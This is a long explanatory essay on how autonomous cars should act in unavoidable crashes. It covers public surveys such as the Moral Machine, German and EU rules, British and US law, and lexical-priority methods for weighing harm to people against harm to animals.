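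People's answers are also inconsistent. In earlier studies of nearly 2,000 people, described in Scientific American, participants said that a car should value occupants and pedestrians equally, but that they would prefer to buy one that put its occupants first. Some critics conclude that researchers should put people in driving simulators and record how they react. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the Moral Machine team reject this. They argue that human reflexes are irrelevant because engineers can program a car in advance to do what people think best "from the comfort of an armchair" instead of what a frightened driver would do in a split second. This is a good reply, but it sets a standard the Moral Machine may not meet, since clicking through a series of cartoon crashes is not obviously a considered judgement. The views on social status that visitors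 stated on the sliders differed from what their clicks had implied.

Some shared preferences may reflect prejudice. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars. Prejudice may also explain the preference for high-status characters. Across 98 countries, Awad and colleagues found that this preference was stronger where incomes were more unequal (a correlation of 0.41). One explanation they offer is that people who regularly encounter inequality absorb it into their moral preferences. Hölzer reports that Jean-François Bonnefon, a member of the team, has since said they included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to inform policy. In the supplement to the original paper, Awad and colleagues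 also state that they do not endorse valuing some people above others.

Defenders of the surveys mostly accept these points but argue that public preferences matter because the cars need public acceptance. If people find the cars' behaviour intolerable, they may refuse to buy them or share the road with them, and any safety benefits would be lost. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash on the day an autonomous vehicle sacrifices children in a dilemma. In their later article, they leave such decisions to policy experts rather than to a referendum. The experts could use public preferences to break a tie, or could overrule them and prepare to explain why. Germany's official rules already go against public preferences on age.

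The argument from acceptance gives regulators a reason to find out what the public thinks. It gives them much less reason to adopt the public's view, because a government can explain a rule that is justified but unpopular. The argument also depends on a prediction about how people will react to real crashes, and a choice between two cartoon outcomes is rather indirect evidence of that. People who click to save the child might be equally outraged to learn that a manufacturer had programmed its cars to aim for the elderly. Paulo and colleagues cite supporting work by De Freitas and Cikara, whose participants felt moral outrage at cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, even when it was not the group they would have saved.

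### Combining surveys with moral theory

In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair propose combining public preferences with moral theory and human rights, rather than simply following those preferences. The core of their proposal is a procedure called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane developed for policy on controversial technologies. The procedure derives from John Rawls's idea that we should adjust our general principles and our judgements about particular cases until they agree.

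In the procedure Hölzer describes, users first choose which moral theories to include. Savulescu and his co-authors favour theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, balanced by widely shared public values. Next, users "launder" the public's preferences by removing those that come from bias or a badly designed study. A survey with an equality option is one way to do this. Users then compare the remaining preferences with the theories. The more closely a policy matches the preferences and coheres with the theories, the more support it gains.

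The preference for saving executives before homeless people would fail at the laundering stage, because it largely disappears when people can choose to treat both equally. The preference for saving the larger group is easier to defend, but its theoretical support is less secure than the survey results might suggest. Philosophers have studied the question through the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a study that Paulo and Kirchmair cite, about 90% of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley, but only about 10% thought it permissible to save the five by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. So people's support for saving more lives depends on how it is done. Paulo and Kirchmair make a similar distinction for cars. They hold that a car in a dilemma may change course to reduce the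 number of deaths, but that no one may deliberately use another person as the obstacle that stops it.

Philosophers have not agreed on why these two cases should differ. Philippa Foot argued that the trolley's driver faces two conflicting duties not to kill and may therefore choose the lesser harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out that a bystander at a switch has no such conflict, because he kills nobody by doing nothing. Yet diverting the trolley still seems permissible. Thomson abandoned that judgement more than thirty years after her original paper. Hölzer argues that Paulo and Kirchmair do not address the consequences of this unresolved debate, one of which might be to stop treating a change of course as an option.

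He also complains that the procedure does not specify how to balance opinion against theory. In Rawls's version, opinion and theory correct each other, whereas Paulo and Kirchmair seem to add them together. This makes little difference where the two agree, but it matters a good deal on age. A preference for children has public support in some surveys, and doctors have sometimes used personal characteristics to decide whom to treat first, but the preference conflicts with the principle that every life counts equally. A regulator who applied the procedure to age would still have to decide how much weight to give a majority of 59% in one study, or a minority in another, against that principle.

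### How firm the agreement is

The preference for sparing people over animals is the best supported. It was the strongest effect in the Moral Machine, and visitors confirmed it when they set the sliders. Bigman and Gray did not ask about animals, so the only evidence that people keep this preference when they can choose to treat both equally comes from the Moral Machine's self-selected visitors. The finding also concerns equal numbers of people and animals, and the strength of the preference varies considerably between countries.

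Saving more lives has almost as much support. People favor it in both forced choices and slider responses, and, on the more plausible reading, when given Bigman and Gray's equality option. However, they agreed to save the larger group when the deaths were certain and the two groups were otherwise alike. The 90% and 10% results on the trolley cases suggest that many would stop supporting this if the car had to use someone as a means of saving the rest.

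Agreement on age is much weaker. Between 23% and 59% of participants would treat young and old differently, depending on how the third answer was worded, and respondents in the Eastern cluster gave age less weight even under a forced choice. Americans are almost evenly divided on people who cross illegally, and opinion varies with a country's wealth and institutions. Participants in the American and British samples broadly agree that the car should ignore gender, fitness and social status.

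## Which of these preferences have become official rules?

In 2021 Germany became the first country to legislate on what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid a crash, according to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023). The law grew out of the work of an ethics commission that the German transport ministry appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the head of a consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

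BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, and Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement them. The report came out a year before the Moral Machine results, so the commission could not have based its rules on that survey. Many of the rules concern liability, data and the handover between car and driver. Under Rule 5, manufacturers should keep dilemmas from arising, for instance by making the car drive defensively or restricting it to roads it can handle. Rules 7, 8 and 9 cover crashes that still happen.

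### The Ethics Commission's rules on crashes

Rule 7 gives human life top priority when legally protected interests conflict. As far as the technology allows, the car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. This is the preference with the broadest public support, and rule 7 extends it to any injury to a person, whereas the Moral Machine covered only deaths. Elsewhere in its report, the Ethics Commission places highly developed animals between people and property because it regards them as sentient beings who deserve protection. A car that can rule out injury to people should therefore hit a fence rather than a dog.

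Members of the Ethics Commission had doubts about rule 7 even as they adopted it. Hitting a road tanker counts as property damage but could cause an oil spill, and other property damage could bring down a city's power grid. A car would have to predict such effects to minimise injuries consistently. The Commission chose the simple ranking anyway because it judged that engineers can implement it now and that it would reduce accidents the most in most cases.

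Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The Ethics Commission holds that these choices depend on the particular situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, and that nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It argues from German criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may still find that he was not culpable. The court judges afterwards, taking the special circumstances into account, whereas a programmer has to decide before those circumstances are known.

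The Ethics Commission also has a more philosophical worry, which its report illustrates with a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff and risk his own life. If the car makes this choice, a programmer has made a life-or-death decision that the Commission thinks belongs to the driver. The Commission also fears a paternalistic state that prescribes the correct ethical choice for everyone.

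Kirchmair, the legal scholar who wrote the book on moral dilemmas with Norbert Paulo, thinks the criminal-law cases are misleading here. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and will kill someone whether he steers left, right or straight on. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a crowded train and kills three workers. Both men were asking whether to punish an individual after the event, whereas a lawmaker has to decide beforehand how every car should behave, even if no court would ever convict anyone. The Ethics Commission partly accepts this point, since it warns in Rule 8 against turning verdicts into programs. But that leaves Kohler's case unresolved, because the car will do something in that situation whether or not anyone has written a rule for it.

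### The unresolved dispute about numbers

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution, so it rejects the preference for the young seen in the Moral Machine. The rule also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

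It is not obvious how a car could reduce the number of injuries without ever offsetting victims. The Ethics Commission starts from a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court considered whether the state may shoot down a hijacked aircraft. The court held that sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims treats those sacrificed as mere instruments. The Ethics Commission thinks programming a car is different because nobody knows at that stage who the victims will be. If the program reduces every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people it eventually harms. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the overall risk of infection but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

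The argument depends heavily on the condition that everyone's risk falls equally. If cars always steered away from the larger group, people who usually walk alone would gain less than people who usually walk with others. Some of those who walk alone might be safer if cars stayed in their lanes. A program that only made cars brake earlier would satisfy the condition much more easily.

After making this argument, the Ethics Commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It then considers a case in which several lives are already in imminent danger, and finds it reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. It admits that it reached no consensus on this case and recommends further study. Kirchmair finds the whole passage confused. One difficulty is that the Commission doesn't explain who counts as already in danger. If three pedestrians are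 ahead of the car and a fourth is standing at the roadside, the fourth is in no danger until the car turns towards him.

The report also doesn't take a clear position on passengers. It says that people don't take on a duty to die for others by getting into a car, so their own safety doesn't automatically come second. But passengers help create the risk, and under rule 9 they must not sacrifice anyone uninvolved.

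### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

Four years later, the German parliament turned parts of these rules into law by amending the Road Traffic Act. The official text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), sets out the requirements for autonomous vehicles in section 1e(2). Under no. 2, the car must obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers and must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

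- (a) its purpose is to avoid and reduce harm;
- (b) if harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of their importance, and the protection of human life has the highest priority;
- (c) if danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it gives them no further weighting by personal characteristics.

Clause (a) adopts part of the Ethics Commission's rule 2, which aims to reduce harm until none is left. The clause calls for reducing harm but doesn't specify by how much, so the developer of nearly any cautious planner could claim that it complies.

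Clause (b) is the legal version of rule 7, with some changes. It does not name animals or property, but covers them as legal interests less important than human life. It also protects human *life*, while rule 7 mentioned personal injury. If a car has to either kill a dog or bruise a cyclist's arm, rule 7 clearly protects the cyclist, but under clause (b) the manufacturer has to work out how important each interest is, since nobody's life is at stake.

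Clause (c) adopts the ban on personal characteristics from rule 9 without the list of examples. Clause (b) uses the German word for harm (*Schädigung*), while clause (c) uses the word for endangerment (*Gefährdung*), a difference that some English translations miss. The ban in clause (c) therefore applies as soon as the car has to put one person or another at risk, even if it will probably hit neither. Clause (b), read literally, applies only when some harm is unavoidable, so it would not cover the earlier example, where the car might harm neither the dog nor the cyclist. A court would probably not read clause (b) so narrowly, but the clause gives no method for comparing a small risk to a person with a large risk to an animal.

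The Act also omits rule 9's guidance on the number of victims. As Kirchmair points out, it neither prohibits offsetting victims nor requires the car to protect as many people as possible. A manufacturer could argue that clause (a) covers this, since injuring two people is less harm than injuring five. Most German legal scholars would answer that the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids that kind of calculation. Kirchmair wants the law to settle the question. He argues that the European Convention on Human Rights neither forbids nor demands a rule in favour of the larger group, and that a car compares chances of avoiding harm, which is very different from deliberately shooting down an aircraft.

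A decree of June 2022 filled one of the gaps. A Mercedes representative had announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first, and the government responded with what became known as the "Mercedes rule". Under this rule, a car that can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside it must not give less weight to protecting those people. A manufacturer may therefore weigh both groups equally, but the rule doesn't specify the rate at which to trade off one group's safety against the other's.

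Other parts of section 1e are much closer to instructions that software can execute. If an obstacle blocks the lane and the car could get round it only by breaking a traffic rule, nos. 3 and 4 require the car to put itself in a "minimal-risk condition", which means stopping in the safest place it can and switching on its hazard lights. It must then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. If the supervisor instead orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, no. 5 requires the car to refuse. Terms such as "endanger" still need interpreting, but these clauses specify what the car must do and in what order. The procedure works because there is time to consult the supervisor once the car has stopped. The Act gives only general priorities for the last second before a crash, when there is no time to do so.

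### The European Union

In September 2020, between the German report and the German law, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. According to Kirchmair, the group doubted that a car could easily switch from a program that minimises risk in general to a separate one for dilemmas. It declined to give a concrete solution for every dilemma and wanted the public to help find solutions. The group was advisory, and it left open whether a car should favour the larger number of people.

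Binding rules followed in 2022. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, explains that EU type-approval law governs whether a manufacturer may put a vehicle on the market, while member states add their own rules on where and how a driverless service may operate. The main EU text on driving systems is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It has since been amended, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

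As adopted in 2022, the regulation required the car to detect the risk of a collision and to brake or steer to avoid "reasonably foreseeable collisions". It also required the car to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. If a risk to one human life or another was unavoidable, the car was not allowed to weight those lives by personal characteristics. Nor was it allowed to put its occupants ahead of people outside it. These last two clauses closely resemble clause (c) of the German Act and the Mercedes rule.

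The regulation did not copy clause (b). Its clauses on emergencies do not rank people above animals, or mention animals. In practice it may lead to much the same behaviour, because the car must minimise risks to road users, and a stray dog is presumably not a road user. The dog would then count as an obstacle that the car should avoid if this adds no risk to the cyclist. These clauses also do not mention numbers of lives. Kirchmair notes that whether "minimise risks" includes steering towards a smaller group to save a larger one depends on who interprets it.

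Unlike section 1e, the regulation stated that the car's strategy "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users involved are. This gives some official support to extra caution around pedestrians and cyclists, but it could conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics. A frail 85-year-old is more vulnerable than an athlete, and a planner that gave her more room for that reason would be using something close to her age and physical constitution. One way to reconcile the clauses is to judge vulnerability by type of road user, so that all pedestrians get the same extra protection.

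### The United Nations, Britain and the United States

The United Nations has drawn up a new regulation on automated driving systems. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes it as the first internationally harmonised framework for the safety, approval and operation of such systems. Shoosmiths calls the regulation's approach technology-neutral and performance-based, meaning it sets results for the car to achieve and lets the manufacturer choose how. An older UN text, Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping, sets conditions for swerving.

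*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compared the UN and EU rules at the time with the German and British ones. It found that the UN and EU rules define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and mostly consider physical harm to people. Although this standard focuses on people, it doesn't rank them above animals, and it has no rule for choosing between larger and smaller groups.

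Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines safe and legal driving in similarly broad terms. A car travels "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Ministers must add a statement of safety principles, which should aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act's safety tests do not rank people above animals or mention numbers of lives. The legality test does allow for software that works with probabilities, since it is based on a level of risk and a car does not necessarily fail it by committing a single infraction. The Act leaves others to decide what level of risk is acceptably low. The 2025 review rated the Act's notion of safety as the most consistent of those it compared, though generic.

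In the United States, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on moral dilemmas. Arizona's 2021 law, for example, requires a driverless car to obey traffic law and to reach a minimal-risk condition if its driving system fails. His survey dates from 2023, so newer state laws could have changed this. Still, Waymo carries far more passengers in American cities than anyone carries in Germany, and the laws he surveyed let the company choose its own priorities.

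Binding law in Germany and the EU now bans weighing lives by personal characteristics, including age, even though the public is divided on age. Of the texts compared here, only the German ones expressly put human life before other interests. Saving more lives also has wide public support, but no binding text adopts it as a rule, and the Ethics Commission said only that it may be justifiable.

### Should rules "speak to code"?

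Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Kirchmair think that even the existing rules do little to control a car. In *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025), they analyse what EU and German law requires a car to do in three traffic scenarios where ethical, legal and practical claims conflict. They conclude that the rules are incomplete and exceptionally vague. Lawmakers have written them in abstract language for human readers, whereas a car's planning software works with logic and numbers. The rules also ignore that the car perceives its surroundings incompletely and can only estimate what will happen next.

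If regulators don't translate the legal language into numbers, manufacturers must do it before the car can drive. Sütfeld and his two co-authors believe the wording is too ambiguous to meaningfully limit manufacturers' choices. They object on principle to leaving private companies to make ethical decisions that greatly affect public safety, however good those decisions are.

The EU phrase "reasonably foreseeable collisions" is hard to encode because it sets no numerical threshold. In the street where the dog ran out, a child might run out from any gap between parked cars. Suppose the software estimates the chance at 1 in 10,000 for each gap. After an accident, a judge can consider all the circumstances and decide whether the collision was foreseeable, but the planner needs a threshold beforehand. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the car would ignore the gaps and carry on at 50 km/h, whereas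 at 1 in 100,000 it would slow down for every one of them. Two manufacturers could choose these two settings and both claim to have followed the regulation, although the second car would be far safer for children and would make everyone's journey much slower. Kirchmair concluded in a 2023 article that "we have to put numbers in the law".

However, a car could follow a precise rule perfectly and still drive dangerously. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) describes magnetic plates in the road that would activate a passing car's speed governor and slow it to 24 km/h. That rule needs no interpretation, but it covers only speed. The paper argues that the rules easiest to formalise are not enough to ensure compliance with the broader duties of drivers. Those duties contain vague terms meant for human readers, which are hard to formalise and often irrelevant to a machine.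 Putting numbers in the law would therefore help only if lawmakers chose the right quantities to regulate.

### The case for leaving room to engineers

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* is more favourable to the general wording. It argues that the UN, EU and British texts allow engineers to apply their usual methods of risk management, in which they identify hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. On this view, engineers can work with the term "unreasonable risk" even though the law attaches no figure to it. The review is much more critical of the German wording, which it calls ambiguous and in places contradictory, and it warns that the uncertainty could needlessly delay the introduction of automated vehicles.

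The two papers agree about German law but disagree about the EU's, because they differ on what a regulation should do. A manufacturer can use established methods to bring total risk below a limit, but those methods don't determine how to divide the remaining risk between a passenger and a cyclist. Two cars with the same total risk could divide it very differently. The review is more convincing on overall safety, but less so than Sütfeld and his co-authors on how to divide the risk.

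Lawmakers also have practical reasons to stay out of the details. *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, which is about AI in general, observes that legislators don't write code. It recommends that they require the people who program and use the machines to build in a set of explicit principles. A number in a statute may also go out of date, because a clearance or probability threshold that suits today's sensors could be too strict or too lax for better ones. The EU has shown that it can amend its technical rules within a few years, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

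Regulators can also supply detail without putting it in the law. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published guidance on the requirements of Regulation 2022/1426 and how manufacturers can show that they meet them. Experts can revise guidance faster than a legislature can revise a statute, although guidance binds manufacturers less firmly.

Other people need to be able to check the numbers, whoever chooses them. Under the German Act, a manufacturer must make a binding declaration that its car meets the conditions of section 1e(2), including the accident-avoidance clauses, before the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit. The vehicle's keeper must store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, which the authority may collect. These data can show what the cars did, but a manufacturer can declare compliance without telling the public which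 trade-off rate it used. Rule 12 in the BMVI report went further by recommending that guidance on programming be as transparent as possible, communicated in public and reviewed by a competent independent body. Engineers could still choose a threshold of 1 in 1,000 under that rule, but they would have to be prepared to defend it openly.

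## Why is "people before animals" easy to write as a rule, and where does it break down?

Engineers who put people before animals seem to avoid the argument over thresholds. The principle compares only two kinds of object, and driving systems already classify what they detect. One person outranks any number of dogs, so engineers don't have to count how many of each are at risk or set a trade-off rate between them. Designers can also cite broad agreement in the surveys and a German law that puts human life first.

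These advantages depend on knowing the outcome of each option. But a car chooses between manoeuvres that each put people and animals at some risk, and the simplest version of the rule then gives answers that many of its supporters would reject.

### A two-step procedure

The planner estimates two numbers for each trajectory, the harm to people and the harm to animals, and keeps them separate. It then follows a short procedure:

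1. Find the lowest harm to people that any trajectory achieves, and discard every trajectory that does worse.
2. From those that remain, choose the trajectory with the least harm to animals.

Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, compares this kind of ranking to alphabetical order. "Azure" comes before "bad" in a dictionary, even though z comes after a, because second letters matter only when the first letters match. In the same way, a trajectory that kills five dogs and injures nobody ranks above one that spares the dogs and injures one person.

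"People before property" has the same structure, with property damage in place of harm to animals. Engineers can combine the two principles by adding a third step. Suppose a car can only hit a cyclist, a dog or a fence, and hitting the fence would not hurt its passengers. The first step discards the trajectory that hits the cyclist, the second discards the one that hits the dog, and the car hits the fence.

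Giving harm to people an infinite weight in a single cost function fails, as Smith shows with the example of a doctor choosing between three medicines. Each cures a fatal disease but may kill the patient, with a chance of 20%, 1% or 1 in 100 million. The doctor should obviously choose the safest, but infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three medicines get the same score. A planner with an infinite weight likewise could not tell safer trajectories from more dangerous ones whenever every trajectory carried some risk to people, which is nearly always. The two-step procedure avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities directly.

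### Ordered rules for collisions

Gerdes and Thornton modelled their own ranking on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, a list from science fiction that begins with a ban on injuring humans. In their version, the car should not:

1. collide with a pedestrian or cyclist;
2. collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding it would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist;
3. collide with any other object, unless avoiding it would mean hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle.

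To follow these rules, the car has to classify objects but not estimate injuries. Gerdes and Thornton thought in 2016 that existing sensors could support this, as long as people accepted some classification errors.

Gurney (2016) argues in *Crashing Into the Unknown* that Asimov's laws would be ineffective in a car because they do not settle what it should do when it cannot avoid harming someone. The ordered rules determine what to do when the possible victims belong to different classes, because the car breaks the lowest-ranked rule it can. They do not help when the car must hit one of two pedestrians.

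The list does not mention animals, so a dog counts as one of the "other objects", like a lamp post. A designer could insert a rule about animals above the one about objects, but the car would then hit a lamp post to spare a squirrel, and the crash could injure its passengers. The difficulty is that the list ranks collisions by what the car hits instead of by who gets hurt. Read literally, it would also have the car hit an oncoming lorry head-on to avoid brushing a cyclist's elbow. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that society might tolerate some worse results in return for cars that clearly respect human life, since such collisions should be very rare.

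Their rules also cover only the car's own collisions. The car must avoid starting a collision, which is a narrower duty than preventing harm. They note that by avoiding one accident, the car could make a collision between other vehicles unavoidable. If the car brakes for a dog and the driver behind swerves into a tree, the car has still followed every rule.

The ranking is also not fully strict in the software they describe, which uses weighted penalties when the car cannot satisfy all the rules. A severe enough violation of a lower-ranked rule could therefore outweigh a slight violation of a higher-ranked one.

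### Rulebooks

The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues keep the priority strict. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher rule. If the designers have ranked every rule against every other, this means comparing outcomes on the highest rule first and using lower rules only to break ties, as in the two-step procedure.

Designers may also leave some rules unranked. They might put harm to people above both harm to animals and damage to property, but not rank the last two against each other because the public has not agreed which matters more. The developer could then decide whether the car hits a sheep or a gate, as long as it protects people first. Censi and colleagues prove that designers can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any preference it already contains. They can add a ranking between two rules,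 add a new rule below all the others, or merge two rules of equal rank, for instance into a weighted sum. A country could therefore add "animals before property" to a shared international rulebook without weakening its protection of people. Censi and colleagues think that, ideally, national regulations based on public debate would set the priorities.

A rulebook can also take account of fault. In one example, an obstacle blocks the car's lane and an oncoming vehicle occupies the other lane. If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, the car hits the obstacle. In a test where traffic approached at 1 metre a second and a crash was unavoidable, giving the two kinds of collision different ranks changed the planned path.

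Fault matters when a car brakes for an animal, because a driver who hits the braking car from behind is usually to blame. Suppose designers made avoiding at-fault collisions the first priority, avoiding collisions with animals the second, and avoiding collisions caused by others the third. Their car would brake hard for a squirrel even with another car close behind, putting the squirrel's safety before that of the driver behind. The designers could still truthfully say that their car puts people before animals whenever it is at fault.

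A more basic limit is that a rulebook ranks complete outcomes, including how everyone else on the road moves. The paper treats planning as a separate subject, so it does not settle how to compare two manoeuvres when each could lead to several outcomes. Engineers have to choose a method for that themselves, and whether "people before animals" stays easy depends on the method they choose.

### The deer: where the rule works

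Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h on a two-lane country road when a deer steps out. Human drivers are generally advised to brake firmly and stay in the lane, even if they hit the deer. A driver who swerves may steer into oncoming traffic, hit a tree or roll the car. Swerving may not save the deer either, since it could run the same way. As Goodall points out, a computer cannot predict with certainty where wildlife will be six seconds later.

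The two-step procedure leads to the same advice. With invented figures, suppose the chances are as follows:

| Manoeuvre | Serious injury to a person | Death of the deer |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on without braking | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| Brake in the lane | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| Swerve | 0.020 | 0.30 |

The first step keeps only braking in the lane, so the planner never has to consider the deer. A cost function would also choose braking unless the designers counted the deer's death as more than 1/28 of a serious human injury. (Swerving raises the risk of serious human injury by 0.018 and lowers the deer's risk of death by 0.50, a ratio of about 1/28.) People who disagree widely about the value of a deer can therefore agree that the car should brake in its lane.

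The deer also benefits from the rule, even though the rule takes no account of it. A deer is heavy enough to endanger the passengers in a collision at speed, so braking protects both them and the deer. A moose is even more dangerous, because it is so tall that its body can come through the windscreen. If swerving around a moose were safer for the passengers than hitting it, the first step would select swerving, and the moose would survive because hitting it would endanger people.

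### The cat: where the rule breaks down

A cat weighs only a few kilograms, so hitting one hardly endangers anyone in the car, and braking for it mainly protects the cat. Suppose a cat runs out on a busy street while another vehicle is following closely. Braking hard cuts the cat's chance of death from 0.95 to 0.30 (these figures are again invented), but it raises the chance that someone is seriously injured, most likely in a rear-end collision, from 0.0001 to 0.0005.

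Strict priority rules out braking hard because it raises the risk to people from 0.0001 to 0.0005. It would also rule out braking hard if the risk rose only from 0.00010000 to 0.00010001. A planner that calculates risks to many decimal places will hardly ever find two trajectories with exactly the same risk to people, so it will hardly ever go on to compare the risks to animals. As a result, the car almost always ignores animals, although its designers meant only to rank them below people.

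An obvious fix is to ignore very small risks, for example by counting any human risk below 0.001 as zero. Both trajectories then tie on harm to people, so the planner moves on to the animals and the car brakes hard. This seems reasonable in a single encounter, but over a million such encounters we should expect 500 serious injuries instead of 100, with 650,000 fewer dead cats. The planner leaves out the 400 additional injuries because it rounds the risk in each encounter down to zero.

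Designers could instead have the planner ignore small differences in human risk, but this can leave it with no best option. Suppose it treats human risks as equal when they differ by less than 0.001, and the car can brake gently, firmly or hard, with human risks of 0.0001, 0.0008 and 0.0015. The planner ranks firm braking above gentle braking, because their human risks count as equal and firm braking is better for the cat. It ranks hard braking above firm braking for the same reason. But it ranks gentle braking above hard braking, because their human risks differ by 0.0014. Comparing every trajectory only with the safest one avoids this problem, and the car then brakes firmly. Even so, over a million encounters, firm braking would cause 700 more injuries than gentle braking.

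A weighted rule handles the original case with one division. Braking hard raises the risk of serious injury by 0.0004 and lowers the cat's risk of death by 0.65. The car should therefore brake hard only if a cat's death counts for more than 0.0004 ÷ 0.65, or about 1/1,600, of a serious injury.

| Rule | Does the car brake hard? | Effect of that choice over a million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | No | No added injuries, and 950,000 cats die |
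| Strict priority, ignoring human risks below 0.001 | Yes | 400 more serious injuries, 650,000 fewer dead cats |
| Weighted sum | Only if a cat's death counts for more than about 1/1,600 of a serious injury | Depends on the weight |

In practice, using the threshold means accepting about 1,600 cats as worth one serious injury, although nobody has decided that they are. The threshold looks more respectful to people than the weighted rule because nobody has to say how many cats an injury is worth. The weighted rule may lead to exactly the same behaviour, but its designers have to write the rate down, so other people can dispute it.

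According to road.cc, a cycling news website, a Google patent assigned a "risk magnitude" of 5,000 to being hit by a truck that blocks the car's view, 20,000 to a head-on crash with another car and 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian. Google used the figures only to demonstrate how its algorithm worked, so they aren't evidence of how its cars weigh risks. But they show that such weights are easy to put into a formula once someone has chosen them.

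### Absolute priority under risk

Philosophers have debated the same difficulty for absolute moral rules, such as a ban on killing innocent people. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006) discuss a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is endangering them on purpose. If he is not, he may count as innocent. A supporter of the ban therefore has to decide how likely it must be that the skier is innocent before the ban applies.

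Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, rejects three possible answers, including the two extremes. If the ban applies whenever there is any chance of breaking it, it forbids almost everything we do, because nearly every action carries some such chance. If it applies only when we are certain of breaking it, it hardly ever applies, because we are rarely certain. A planner that put people first only when it was certain of injuring someone would ignore them in nearly every situation.

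The remaining answer is a risk threshold, but Huemer objects that risks add up. Two actions may each fall just below the threshold while together they exceed it, so each is permissible but doing both is forbidden. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and a car has three encounters with cats, each with a 0.0005 risk of injuring somebody. Each encounter is below the threshold, but the chance that at least one injures somebody is about 0.0015, which is above it.

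Huemer's main example is criminal punishment. Suppose courts convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is a thousandth of the permitted threshold. Over millions of trials, they will still almost certainly punish someone innocent. Anyone who held that this combined risk must stay below the threshold would have to abolish the courts. The example fits autonomous vehicles unusually well because a manufacturer, unlike a driver who brakes for a cat, writes a policy and can estimate beforehand how many people it will injure.

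One reply is to limit total risk by forbidding any action that would take the running total over the threshold. Huemer answers that we would then have to decide whose actions count. If everyone's count, courts must demand stronger proof after each trial held in any court. If only one's own count, a juror who has already helped convict a defendant whose guilt was uncertain needs more evidence than a fellow juror who has not. A similar limit for cars would also have odd results. If every manufacturer were allowed the same number of injuries, a company with a million cars would reach the limit long before a company with a thousand, and its cars would have to stop braking for cats while the smaller company's cars still braked for them.

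Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual. A society may then run courts that are bound to punish some innocent people, provided that no particular person faces too high a risk. A manufacturer could likewise argue that braking for cats adds very little to the risk of any one road user. Huemer objects that such a limit can favour a far more destructive action if its victims are chosen at random. He sets the limit at 10% and imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The limit rules out shooting the man but allows destroying a city, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

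Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, thinks defenders of strict priority can answer the objection about adding up risks. In his example, an official is deciding whether to raise a speed limit, and raising it is safe enough only if the public is careful. She may be confident enough that people are careful on weekdays, and confident enough that they are careful at weekends, but not that they are careful all week. She should then raise the limit if she considers each period separately, but not if she considers them together. Lee-Stronach replies that strict priority alone does not determine which framing is right. The contradiction disappears once the official decides whether she is concerned with the risk to particular people or with the risk that somebody, somewhere, gets hurt.

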